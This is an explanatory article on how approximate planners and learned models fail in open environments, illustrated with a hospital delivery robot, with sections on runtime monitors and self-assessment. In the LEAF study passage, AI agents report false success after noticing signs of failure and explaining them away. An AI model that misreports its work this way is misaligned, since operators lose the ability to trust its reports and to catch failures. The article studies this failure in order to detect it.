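# How approximate planners and learned models fail in changing real-world conditions, and how self-assessment can flag it

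## What approximate planners and learned models are, and why both are used

An approximate planner is a program that chooses actions by looking ahead, using shortcuts to make the calculation fast enough to be practical. A learned model is a program fitted to data, which may recognise objects, predict what happens next or choose actions itself. Delivery robots, driverless cars and software agents often combine the two. The model predicts what each action would lead to, and the planner picks the action with the best predicted result. Both can work well in the conditions their designers tested and then fail elsewhere without any visible error. Anyone who deploys such a system or judges whether it is ready needs to find those failures in advance or catch them as they happen.

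Hospitals already use machines of this kind. *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre who used to make 10 to 15 trips a day carrying specimens. The assistant's employer has since extended its specimen robots to an outpatient site. The city news agency Агентство «Москва» reports in *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026) that six robots in two Moscow hospitals made more than 4,500 successful deliveries in three months, including 2,851 for laboratories.

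The running example is an invented robot that carries blood and tissue samples from wards and clinics to a laboratory, across a busy site with several buildings. A stored map gives the route. A learned model predicts where nearby people will walk over the next five seconds, and an approximate planner uses that prediction to choose a path among them five times a second.

This design has been tested on a real robot. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, ran a robot in a room 3.5 metres square while two people walked about building towers of blocks. The planner planned 4.8 seconds ahead in 12 steps, compared 2,000 sampled paths, and replanned between 8 and 50 times a second, depending on how long the prediction took.

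### The robot's decision problem

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed, the positions and speeds of the people nearby, and whether the fire door is open. An *action* is one choice of speed and steering, held for a quarter of a second. In this example, the robot has ten actions to choose from. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Stratton and colleagues instead use a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Their cost grows with the robot's distance from its goal, with intrusion on people's personal space, and with any overlap with the edge of the room.

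A *policy* is a rule, often learned, that maps what the system observes to what it does. The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a plan or prediction covers, 20 for this robot. The *value* of a state is the total reward that the robot can expect from there to the horizon if it acts as well as possible. With $t$ steps left,

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big]$$

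For each action $a$, the formula adds the immediate reward to the average value of the states $s'$ the action might lead to, then takes the largest total. With no steps left, the value is zero. The term $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. A learned model that predicts these probabilities is called a *world model*. The result can be wrong because the model gets $P$ wrong or because the planner fails to find the true maximum.

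The formula also assumes that the robot knows the state, but it never quite does. Cameras and laser scanners return *observations*, and several different states can produce the same observation, a problem called *partial observability*. For example, a corridor looks the same whether or not a nurse is about to step out of a side room. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, describes the standard approach, in which the robot keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in. The robot updates this belief after every action and observation, and uses it to plan. Stratton and colleagues could skip this step because motion-capture cameras tracked everyone in the room, but a hospital corridor has no such cameras.

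### Why the planner has to take shortcuts

With 10 actions to choose from at each of 20 steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible action sequences. The robot has a fifth of a second to plan, but a computer checking a billion sequences per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

Cleverer methods avoid listing every sequence. When two sequences lead to the same state, a program can use the formula above to calculate that state's value once and reuse it. This helps if there are few states, but a robot and five pedestrians on a floor of 1,000 squares already have $10^{18}$ possible combinations of positions, without counting their speeds. Partial observability makes the problem far worse, because a good plan then has to specify what to do after each thing the robot might observe. With only two possible observations per step, a full 20-step plan specifies an action for about a million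 different situations, and the number of such plans is a one followed by about a million zeros.

Finding the best plan under partial observability is PSPACE-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. Kurniawati recalls that most benchmark problems once had fewer than 30 states and still took the best algorithms many hours. The breakthrough was to approximate. A method that computed values only at a sample of beliefs handled 870 states in about 50 hours, and its successors have made the approach practical for many real robots. Their plans are not optimal, but they often make a robot much more robust than one that ignores uncertainty.

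Each shortcut relies on an assumption about the world. Planning only five seconds ahead assumes that nothing later should change the present choice, and comparing 2,000 paths out of $10^{20}$ assumes that a good one is among them. These assumptions usually hold, or nobody would use the planner, but the program takes the same shortcuts even when they don't.

### Why the model is learned

Nobody knows how to write down $P$ for people in a corridor, because people slow down to read a phone, wait for a friend or change their minds at a junction. In practice, the choice is between a crude rule and a model fitted to recordings of people walking.

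A simple rule can predict people's movements at least as accurately as a learned model. Stratton and colleagues compared several predictors inside the same robot planner, with 80 participants at two sites, in Michigan and Toulouse. One predictor assumed that people keep walking at their present velocity, and another was a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians. The standard measure of error is the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. It was 1.15 metres in Michigan and 0.93 in Toulouse for the constant-velocity rule, and 1.20 and 1.09 for the network. These are all large errors in a room 3.5 metres across. Yet people moved more smoothly around the robot when it used the network, and one participant wrote that it felt as though a human were driving it by remote control. The case for learned models therefore can't rest on average accuracy alone. They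 can pick up patterns that a simple rule leaves out, such as how two people make way for each other.

Other parts of the job can hardly be done without a learned model. Recognising a wheelchair in a camera image requires one, and increasingly so does controlling an arm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), for example, describes policies that neural networks learn by imitating human demonstrations. But data only cover what someone recorded, so a learned model depends on its own assumption, that the people and places it encounters in use resemble those in the data.

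### Failures without an error message

When a motor controller loses power, a program crashes, or a sensor returns nothing, an error code appears in the log. Engineers have long experience with such obvious failures.

Suppose a porter comes down the corridor pushing an empty bed, faster than most people walk. The prediction model was fitted to people walking without anything to push, so it predicts a smooth, believable path but underestimates the porter's speed. Given that prediction, the planner finds room to pass in front of the bed and correctly picks that path as the best-scoring of its 2,000 candidates. The wheels follow the path to the centimetre, and the robot ends up in the bed's way even though every component has run normally. Stratton and colleagues describe how a prediction that underestimates a walker's speed can lead a robot to cross in front and block the way in the same manner.

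The final report can be just as misleading. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that completing a physical task depends on effects in the world, and that a plausible sequence of actions does not show that those effects occurred. If the hospital robot's software logs a delivery whenever the robot reaches the laboratory door, it will count a tube stuck in the compartment as delivered.

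More capable systems have the same problem. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI agents, general-purpose models that take in camera images and issue commands, on 40 tasks with a simulated robot arm. Each task contained a hidden trap, such as a lock that opens anticlockwise or a card too thin to pick up from above. At the end of each attempt, the agent had to state whether the task was complete without being told whether it had succeeded. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on the first attempt in 50% of runs. When the visual sign of failure was subtle, agents often noted that something looked wrong, explained it away and declared success. The two leading agents struggled mainly with diagnosis, as most of the errors disappeared when the researchers revealed the hidden cause. Because the traps were deliberate, the 50% success rate is weak evidence of how the agents would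 perform in ordinary use. The false reports of success matter more, since a hospital that relied on them would have no reason to check further.

### Tested conditions and open environments

The obvious safeguard is to test how often the robot succeeds. A high success rate is useful evidence, but it is weaker than it appears, even before conditions change.

Suppose the robot fails on a fraction $p$ of trips. The chance of $n$ clean trips in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, which is roughly $3/n$. That comes to 13.9% after 20 trips without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying learned policies, gives a similar figure: about 45 clean runs to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. To show fewer than one failure in 10,000 trips, the hospital robot would need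 some 30,000 clean ones, or about two years at 40 trips a day. (The Moscow figure can't support an estimate like this, because it counts only successful deliveries.)

The arithmetic also holds only if test trips are a fair sample of future trips. If the robot always fails in a condition that occurs on one trip in 1,000, its average success rate can still be 99.9%, and a test of 500 trips has a 61% chance of never including that condition. At 40 trips a day, the hospital would then encounter it about every 25 days.

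Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about these events. In perception, ordinary examples can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem gets harder as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. Evaluating safety by ordinary driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, and the University of Michigan (2026) puts the upper end in the billions.

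An average can also be the wrong measure. In the tower-building study, people and robot together got slightly less done when the predictions were more accurate. Stratton and colleagues attribute this to errors of equal size having very different effects. A one-metre error in predicting someone's position is harmless if they are walking away from the robot, but may not be if they are walking towards it.

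All this concerns *tested conditions*, the situations that the designers described in advance or covered with training data and tests. A chess program never has to leave them, because the rules fix every piece and every move. A hospital is an open environment, where building work closes a corridor, a ward moves, or the children's unit starts letting patients drive to surgery in toy cars. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, distinguish known unknowns, such as how crowded the corridor will be on a Tuesday, from unknown unknowns, which nobody thought to list. They argue that the usual mathematics of machine learning excludes unknown unknowns by assuming that use will match training. They quote an opposing view from the economist Milton Friedman, who rejected the distinction and held that people can be treated as if they gave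 a probability to every event. The dispute matters less than it seems for someone testing a robot, because even with a well-chosen probability for "something not on the list", the tester still has no test for the toy cars.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first published in 2015) notes that a proof of safe behaviour has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the behaviour meets these requirements". A system with a valid proof can still do harm when the assumptions are false in the real world.

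### Monitors, self-assessment and fallbacks

Testing can't cover everything, so some of the checking has to happen while the robot works. A *monitor* is a component that watches the running system and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Agia argues for monitors by distinguishing capability, what a policy can do in a demonstration, from reliability, what it does day after day in varying conditions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes monitoring as a trade-off because it gives weaker guarantees than a proof but works on systems too complicated to prove anything about. Some monitors check only what has already happened, while others forecast the next few seconds and raise the alarm before a rule is broken.

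*Self-assessment* is a system's own estimate of whether it can do a task or has done it. *Can you do this?* (2020) distinguishes estimates made before, during and after the task. Before setting out, the hospital robot might estimate its chance of reaching the laboratory within 20 minutes. On the way, it might report that it is running late, and afterwards, whether the samples arrived. In the user study of *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), people working with a robot had fewer task failures when it reported an estimate beforehand. The same paper warns that such an estimate can quickly become outdated on longer or more complex tasks. The mistaken claims of success in LEAF are failures of self-assessment after the task.

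A monitor can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded, and a *missed failure* is a failed run with no alarm early enough to prevent harm. *Lead time* is the time between an alarm and the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. If the robot needs a second to brake and the alarm sounds half a second before the robot hits the bed, the run counts as a missed failure.

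Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed failures, and vice versa. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor with two warning signs, unfamiliar observations and unusually scattered actions. Requiring both signs before raising an alarm gave far fewer false alarms and still caught 91% of failures. Accepting either sign is better when speed and a high catch rate matter most, for instance where a failure could injure someone.

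The *fallback* is what the system does after an alarm instead of following its normal plan. The hospital robot might slow down, stop, or call a porter to take the samples the rest of the way. Whether each is safe depends on where the robot is. Stopping is usually harmless in a wide corridor, but much less so in the doorway of the only working lift.

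## How shortcuts in planning fail

A planner can choose badly even when its model of the world is exactly right. The hospital robot's model may include the correct probability that a door is locked or that a walker will step aside. But the robot has only a fifth of a second to plan, so it skips some of the calculation, which may include the part it needed to choose well. Five common shortcuts fail in different ways. Some leave obvious traces, such as a robot riding the same lift up and down, while others leave none until the robot is stuck.

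### Treating likely outcomes as certain

A quick way to plan under uncertainty is to ignore it. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that rewrites a problem so that every action has only one possible result, passes it to a fast planner called FF, and follows the plan FF returns. If anything unexpected happens, the program plans again from the new situation.

Planners can remove chance from a problem in two ways. They can keep only the most likely outcome of each action, or they can turn every possible outcome into a separate action to choose from, as if a driver could choose not to have a puncture.

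This crude method did well. The most-likely-outcome version won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty in 2004, where most entrants reasoned about probabilities explicitly. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the 2006 competition's problems, and it outperformed every official entrant overall, coming first in five of the nine problem families and never lower than second. In many of these problems, a mishap adds only a few steps. If a dropped block lands on the table, for example, the program replans and continues.

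One 2004 problem, however, offered two routes, only one of which had spare tyres along it. A car with a flat tyre and no spare was stuck for good. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while another entrant reached it in all 30. On the 2006 tyre problems the all-outcomes version succeeded 82% of the time, but Yoon and colleagues found that many of these problems needed no careful choice of route, and that on the others the program seemed to have been lucky. They concluded that most competition problems had not tested the hard part of planning under uncertainty.

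Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out when the method loses, and the blogger treszkai summarises their conditions in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*. The problem must have more than one way to the goal, a real choice between them, and a dead end (a state from which the goal can't be reached) that one choice makes more likely than another. Their example is a person stuck on a roof who can call for someone to put the ladder back, which always works, or climb down alone, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. If the planner ignores the fall because it is the less likely outcome, climbing down looks safe and quick.

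The same failure can occur in route planning. Suppose a van can take a short route of three legs, each with a 20% risk of a puncture, with no spare tires along the way. It arrives with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%. A longer route of five legs has a spare at every stop, so the van always arrives. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each leg leaves out punctures, so both routes succeed in its model and it picks the short one. A planner that keeps all the outcomes but can choose which one occurs also picks the short route, by choosing "no puncture" three times. If the van then has a puncture, the planner replans but finds no plan, because the van can't move without a spare.

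A partial fix is to penalize unlikely outcomes, so that the planner looks for the single most probable sequence of events that reaches the goal. This gets the person off the roof safely, but it still picks the wrong route for the van. The most probable sequence on the short route is three legs without a puncture, at 51%, while on the long route it is five legs without a puncture, at 33%. The long route is better because all its other sequences also end well, but the planner ignores them when it compares only the most probable sequence on each route.

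Another repair is to choose more carefully which outcome to treat as certain. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, point out that on a standard benchmark of this kind, a planner gets the best possible results by assuming a flat tyre after every move. The same assumption works for the van because it leaves no valid plan that uses the short route. Their program tries every such assumption on a small version of the problem and keeps the one that does best in simulation. This took about two minutes at most in their tests.

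But this pessimism works for the tyre problem but for few others. A hospital robot that planned as though every lift would break down would never leave the ground floor. In a harder benchmark, where putting down a block can destroy the table, Pineda and Zilberstein found that no single assumption was good enough. Their planner had to account for up to three unexpected outcomes per plan, and it still solved only 252 of 500 rounds, compared with 187 and 200 for the two versions of FF-Replan.

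Planning against several sampled futures is more general, though it multiplies the computing time by the number of futures. How the planner combines the results also matters. Yoon and colleagues suggest taking the most common first action among the resulting plans. Under that rule, the van still takes the short route, because it is the quicker way to arrive in 51% of futures. Averaging each route's success over all the futures gives 51% for the short route and 100% for the long one, so the van takes the long route.

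The failure is easier to notice where there is no dead end. In *POrTAL*, Conway, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot looking for a package in a two-storey building, where each lift ride counted as ten steps. FF-Replan sent the robot to the package's most likely location, even if that was on the other floor. If the package wasn't there and the next most likely location was on the original floor, the robot went straight back. A monitor can detect this by counting replans and repeated visits to the same place.

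Conway and colleagues propose an alternative that samples possible locations for the missing items, makes a complete plan for each, and combines the plans in a tree that weighs the travel required against the chance of finding something. It needed significantly fewer steps than FF-Replan in every version of the lift problem, but it had 4 or 16 seconds to plan each action, whereas FF-Replan needed almost no time. They have not tried it on a physical robot, and they warn that it will do badly in some problems that require planning ahead to avoid dead ends.

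Counting replans can't warn that the van will be stranded, because the first replan comes after the puncture. The warning has to come before departure, from simulating the chosen plan many times with the original probabilities restored. The van would be stranded in about half of those runs.

### Assuming that uncertainty will clear up by itself

A robot may also be unsure of the current state, so it has to plan from a belief about it. One method that needs little computation is QMDP, which Conway and colleagues credit to a 1995 paper by Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling. It assumes that the robot will know the state exactly after one step.

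QMDP begins by solving an easier problem in which the robot always knows the state. This gives $Q(s,a)$, the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The score of an action under belief $b$ is then a weighted average:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The robot takes the action with the highest score. Almost all the work happens in advance, so the method is very fast in use.

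Suppose the hospital robot faces two identical doors. One leads to the laboratory and gives a reward of +10, the other leads to a staircase and gives −100, and going through either ends the task. Looking at the sign gives −1 and reveals which door is which, while waiting gives 0 and reveals nothing. The discount factor is 0.95, so a reward counts for 5% less with each step of delay. When each door is equally likely to lead to the laboratory, the scores are as follows.

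| Action | QMDP score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Go through either door | −45 | −45 |
| Look at the sign | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 8.08 |

QMDP scores waiting at $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$ because it assumes that the robot will know the right door one step later. It scores looking at 8.5, which is the same 9.5 minus a penalty of 1, so the robot waits. Waiting leaves the robot's belief at fifty-fifty, so the scores stay the same and it waits forever. Waiting is actually worth only $0.95 \times 8.5$, or about 8.08, because the robot still has to look afterward.

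Looking scores exactly 1 less than waiting under every belief, not just at even odds, so QMDP never looks. In general, QMDP gives no credit for the information gained from an action, because it assumes that the information will arrive anyway.

A robot often gets the information it needs without taking any extra action. For example, a robot whose camera runs all the time learns where it is by driving, and QMDP can then work well. QMDP fails when the robot must act deliberately to find something out, such as by turning to read a sign, asking a nurse or opening the compartment to check that the tube is inside.

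This failure is easy to detect while the robot runs, because the robot repeats an action, its belief stays the same, and it keeps predicting a reward of 9.5 without getting any closer to it. A timer that triggers an observation after a few idle steps would fix this case, but someone would have to think of it beforehand.

The proper fix is to plan over beliefs, so that the search includes what the robot would learn from each action and what it would do next. But a shallow search still fails here. If the robot searches one step ahead this way and uses QMDP scores after that, waiting scores $0.95 \times 9.5$, or 9.03, and still beats reading the sign. With two steps, waiting scores 8.57 and still wins. With three, it drops to 8.15 and the robot reads the sign. Without the discount, the robot would never read the sign, however many steps it searched. Each extra step also multiplies the computation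 that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

### Searching too few futures, or too short ones

Most planners can't examine every sequence of actions, so many of them sample. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences, tries out one path through it at a time, and records the average result for each action. UCT, a widely used version, decides which action to try next with the score

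$$\bar{X}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{m_i}}$$

Here $\bar{X}_i$ is the average result of action $i$ so far, $m_i$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $m$ is the number of times the search has reached this point. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. UCT spends most of its time on actions that have gone well so far, so it relies on an action's average result being a fair guide to the best result further down the tree.

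A simple chain of choices breaks this assumption. At each of ten points, the program can stop or go on. Stopping gives a reward of 0.9 at the first point, 0.8 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the tenth, but going on all ten times gives a reward of 1. Until the search finds that final reward, everything past the first point looks worse than stopping there. The bonus occasionally sends the search further, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits. To go past a point $m$ times in a chain of $D$ steps, the search must first reach that point at least about $e^{m/2D^2}$ times. The same relation applies at every earlier point, so the exponentials are nested.

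*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed that, in the worst case, the reward UCT loses can grow at least as fast as an exponential of an exponential of the depth. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the proofs and extended the doubly exponential result to the search rule in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. For a chain of 20 steps with typical settings, the 2024 paper's formula gives at least $2^{256}$ tries, about $10^{77}$, before the search first finds the best reward, while checking every sequence would take about a million tries. The paper's worked figure is even larger, but doesn't follow from the formula as printed.

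These are worst-case bounds, and they hold only under certain conditions. The proof for AlphaZero assumes that the network guiding the search has no preference between stopping and going on, but a well-trained network would help with that choice. Orseau and Munos also note that when each action has only one possible result, the bounds don't apply to a program that never revisits a finished branch. And AlphaZero plays chess very well, so chess can't consist mainly of chains like this one.

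A milder form of the problem is common in robotics, where the reward often comes only at the end of a long task. POMCP, which applies this kind of sampling to beliefs, tries mostly random continuations, few of which end with a package delivered. Conway and colleagues had to add rewards for intermediate steps, such as finding an item, before POMCP learned anything useful in reasonable time. Even with those rewards, their own planner often did better with 4 seconds per action than POMCP did with 16.

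Planners that average outcomes can also miss a *trap*, which in a game is a move that looks good against most replies but loses to one of them. If 19 of the opponent's 20 replies lead to a win (+1) and one to a loss (−1), the move averages 0.9 and looks better than a solid alternative worth 0.6, but a competent opponent will choose the one reply that beats it. UCT shifts towards the opponent's best replies as it collects more samples, but the search may run out of time first, particularly if the refutation takes several exact moves.

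The hospital robot has no opponent, so its traps are more likely to come from a short planning horizon. At one metre per second, a five-second plan covers five metres. Suppose a side corridor heads towards the laboratory but ends after eight metres at a locked door that the stored map shows as open. From the entrance, every five-metre path down the corridor looks like progress. The robot drives in until the door comes within range, then backs out. If it doesn't update the map, the corridor looks attractive again as soon as the robot leaves it.

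Searching further ahead usually helps, but it can also make a program's judgments less accurate. In a two-player game, a position is lost for the player to move only if every available move loses. Suppose a program misjudges each resulting position 10% of the time, independently. If the position is lost and has five moves, the program wrongly rates it a win 41% of the time, because one mistake is enough. If the position has two moves and both win, the program wrongly rates it a loss only 1% of the time, because it would have to misjudge both. Each additional level of search repeats this process, so errors can grow or shrink depending on how often a single move decides the outcome.

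Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau found that this can make a program choose worse moves when it searches deeper. In Nau's artificial board game, each final position was randomly and independently a win or a loss, and programs that looked further ahead picked the right move less often. Looking further ahead did help in a variant where neighbouring positions had similar values. In later experiments, Nau and colleagues found the effect most likely when there are many options at each step, neighbouring positions have little in common, and the program's evaluation has few distinct scores.

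A robot crossing an open floor should mostly be safe from this kind of failure, since a path ten centimetres to the left is about as good. Entering a lift is riskier, because a small difference in position or timing can decide whether the robot gets in or blocks the doorway.

One check that takes little computation during use is to compare the search's top-ranked action halfway through its time with its final choice. If they often differ, the search has not settled, and more time might change the answer again. But the check can't detect a search that has settled on the wrong answer. In the chain, for example, UCT would select stopping at the first point both halfway through and at the end.

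Looking further ahead can help, but doubling the hospital robot's horizon from 20 steps to 40 increases the number of sequences from $10^{20}$ to $10^{40}$. Keeping the plan short and adding an estimate of the remaining journey from the stored map usually takes less computation, but the estimate is only as good as the map. The planner can also check every possible sequence for the first few steps before it starts sampling. With ten actions, three steps make only 1,000 sequences, and checking them all is enough to rule out the shallowest traps.

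### Predicting people as if the robot weren't there

The hospital robot predicts where people will walk and chooses its path accordingly. As a shortcut, it treats those predictions as fixed, even though people may change course in response to the robot.

Suppose two nurses walk side by side towards the robot down the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide. Together they take up 1.3 metres, which leaves 55 centimetres on each side, and the robot is 60 centimetres wide. Even if the robot predicts exactly where the nurses would walk in an empty corridor, it finds no path past them. But the nurses would see the robot and move to one wall, leaving 1.1 metres for it to pass.

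Past a certain density of people, a planner finds every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes large, pointless detours. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem and argues that better predictions of people's movements aren't enough to fix it. Many researchers had blamed uncertainty, because when the robot can't predict people well, the region each person might occupy spreads until it fills the room. Better predictions shrink those regions, but even if the planner knows everyone's path exactly, each extra person adds another fixed obstacle to the same floor, so the best path can only get worse. A hospital whose robot keeps freezing could therefore spend a lot on a better predictor and see little improvement.

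People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman's fix predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, and treats any combination of paths in which two of them come too close as unlikely. The robot then follows its own path from the most probable combination.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*). The robot had to travel six metres through whoever was there, and the team completed 488 runs over about three months. Patrons barely noticed the first version of the robot, so the team made it bulkier and more conspicuous. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The team counted those runs as unsafe, so the figures measure near misses and stand-offs.

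The planner that predicted people independently was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs. The full cooperative planner, which also modelled where in the cafeteria people were heading, was unsafe in 19% of its 108 runs. A version without the destination model was unsafe in 28%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from cooperation. The independent planner often crept along the walls rather than freezing in place. It was looking for a path that nobody would cross, but it couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely.

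Trautman and colleagues also ran a cautious planner that only drove straight ahead and slowed for people. It was always safe, but it stopped making progress above about 0.5 people per square metre. Above 0.8, even the cooperative planner consistently failed. The paper describes the cooperative planner as comparable with human remote operators at densities near 1 person per square metre, while the later journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), gives 0.8, which fits the safety results better. The operator who walked near the robot probably also affected the crowd. This applied to every planner, so it casts less doubt on the comparison between planners than on the absolute figures.

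A freezing robot is easy to spot in the log because its speed drops towards zero and all its candidate paths score badly, while the people around it keep walking without difficulty. Wall-hugging is less obvious, but it makes the robot's path much longer than the direct route.

If a planner that anticipates cooperation simply assumed that people would give way, the robot would become pushy and possibly dangerous. Trautman avoids this by giving the robot no priority over anyone else and by updating the prediction as people move, so that the robot goes around someone who clearly isn't yielding. This works only if the robot notices in time that the person isn't yielding. Nearly all cafeteria patrons can step aside, but a patient on crutches or a porter with a bed may not be able to.

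Joint prediction also takes a lot of computation. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, notes that the number of samples needed to cover the possibilities by plain sampling grows as $2^{2nT}$ for $n$ agents and $T$ steps. For five agents and the hospital robot's 20 steps, that is about $10^{60}$, so practical versions need shortcuts too. The cafeteria planner considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Avoiding the places where freezing happens takes less computation. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, predict the zone where the robot might freeze or get in people's way, and steer around it. The robot has to take a detour, and a 2.4-metre corridor doesn't have room for one.

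### Acting on a plan that is out of date

Planning takes time, and conditions change while the planner works. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres in 0.2 seconds, so a plan that takes 0.2 seconds to compute starts from a point 3 metres behind the car. The shortcut is to treat the plan as if it were current.

The delay is usually longer than the planning time. Suppose the planner spends 0.2 seconds turning a camera image into a plan, and the car follows that plan until the next one arrives 0.2 seconds later. By then the image is 0.4 seconds old, and the car has moved 6 metres since it was taken. Any camera or network delay adds to this.

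At walking speed the distances are smaller, but the gaps are smaller too. If the hospital robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a bed coming the other way at 2, the distance between them shrinks by 60 centimetres in 0.2 seconds and by 1.2 metres in 0.4. The effect would have been hard to notice in the cafeteria, because the cautious planner there limited the robot to 0.3 metres per second and replanned about every tenth of a second, so the robot moved at most about 3 centimetres between plans. The cafeteria results may therefore not carry over to a hospital with a faster robot.

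Fixing other shortcuts can make this one worse, because a planner that considers more futures or predicts people jointly takes longer, so its plans are older by the time they are ready. Conway and colleagues allowed 4 to 16 seconds per action, with the robot planning its next action while it carried out the current one. That was reasonable in their simulation, where people stood still. In a hospital corridor, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than 5 metres in 4 seconds. If planning time grows with the number of people nearby, plans will be oldest in a crowd, and the average planning time over a whole day won't show this.

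This is the easiest of the five failures to monitor. If every observation has a time stamp, the monitor can calculate the age of the data behind each command with one subtraction. It can also compare the positions the plan assumed for the robot and the people nearby with their current positions. It should check the longest delays, since a single late plan can cause a collision.

A common remedy is to predict where everything will be when planning finishes, say 0.2 seconds later, and plan from there. This works well for the robot's own motion, because the program has a record of the commands already sent to the wheels, but less well for people, who can stop or turn in that time. Another option is a hard deadline, after which the planner must return the best plan it has found so far, with some loss of quality.

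Many robots could also use a simple check that runs much faster than the planner, compares the current path with the latest laser scan, and stops the robot if something is in the way. Such a check can't find a better route, and the robot still needs room to stop. The cafeteria robot needed half a second to stop from full speed, so its cautious planner predicted people's movements half a second ahead. A faster or heavier robot would have to predict further ahead, and would brake more often for people who were about to step aside.

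## How learned models fail when conditions change

Learned models have their own failures, which occur mostly when the data they receive in use differ from their training data. Engineers call any such difference *distribution shift*.

### Four kinds of change

A model's error rate can rise when familiar cases appear in new proportions. Suppose the hospital robot's model mispredicts 2% of people on foot and 20% of people in wheelchairs. If 5% of the people in a corridor use wheelchairs, the model is wrong 2.9% of the time. If an orthopaedic clinic then moves in and the share rises to 40%, the overall error rate rises to 9.2%, even though the rate for each group is unchanged. Anyone who had recorded a separate error rate for each group could have calculated this before the clinic moved in.

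The link between a cue and an outcome can also change. In the recordings, people in blue uniforms nearly always step aside, because they are porters who know the robot. The hospital then puts its porters in green and gives the blue uniforms to new volunteers, who don't know to move. The camera images may look much the same, so a monitor that checks for unusual images could easily miss the change. It shows up only when people in blue keep failing to move as predicted. Much of the research on models' confidence under shift leaves this case out. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) says the main studies deal with *covariate shift*, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same.

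A learned model can fail when it meets something absent from its training data, such as a portable X-ray machine with an arm that sticks out at head height. It can also fail on new combinations of familiar things. Lehman and colleagues mention self-driving cars that falter when they encounter traffic lights on the back of a trailer. The training data may well include both traffic lights and trailers, so checking it for missing object types would not reveal the gap.

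Finally, the system's own actions can create new situations. If the robot cuts a corner too tightly, it ends up facing a wall from 30 centimetres away. No recording contains that view because the people who drove the robot to make the recordings never went there. Staff may also develop new behaviour, such as walking straight across the robot's path once they learn that it always stops for them.

### Why confidence need not fall

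One might hope that an unfamiliar input would at least make a model less confident. In many classifiers it can do the opposite.

A logistic classifier adds up its inputs with fixed weights to get a score $z$, then converts it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the robot tells wheelchairs from people on foot by their width in the laser scan, with $z = (\text{width in cm} - 65)/5$. The widest wheelchair in the training data is 75 centimetres wide, so it scores 2, for a confidence of 88%. A laundry cage 115 centimetres wide scores 10, so the classifier labels it a wheelchair with more than 99.99% confidence, even though no training example was close to that width. The confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between the two labels, regardless of its distance from the nearest training example.

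Large neural networks can behave the same way. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores change linearly. If you keep scaling up almost any input, it eventually enters a region that extends forever. From there, the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, so the network's confidence approaches 100%.

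The theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues cite many reports of confident errors on unfamiliar images. They reduced the problem by also training networks to give low confidence on artificial noise. This lowered confidence on unrelated types of photograph too, with little loss of accuracy on the original task.

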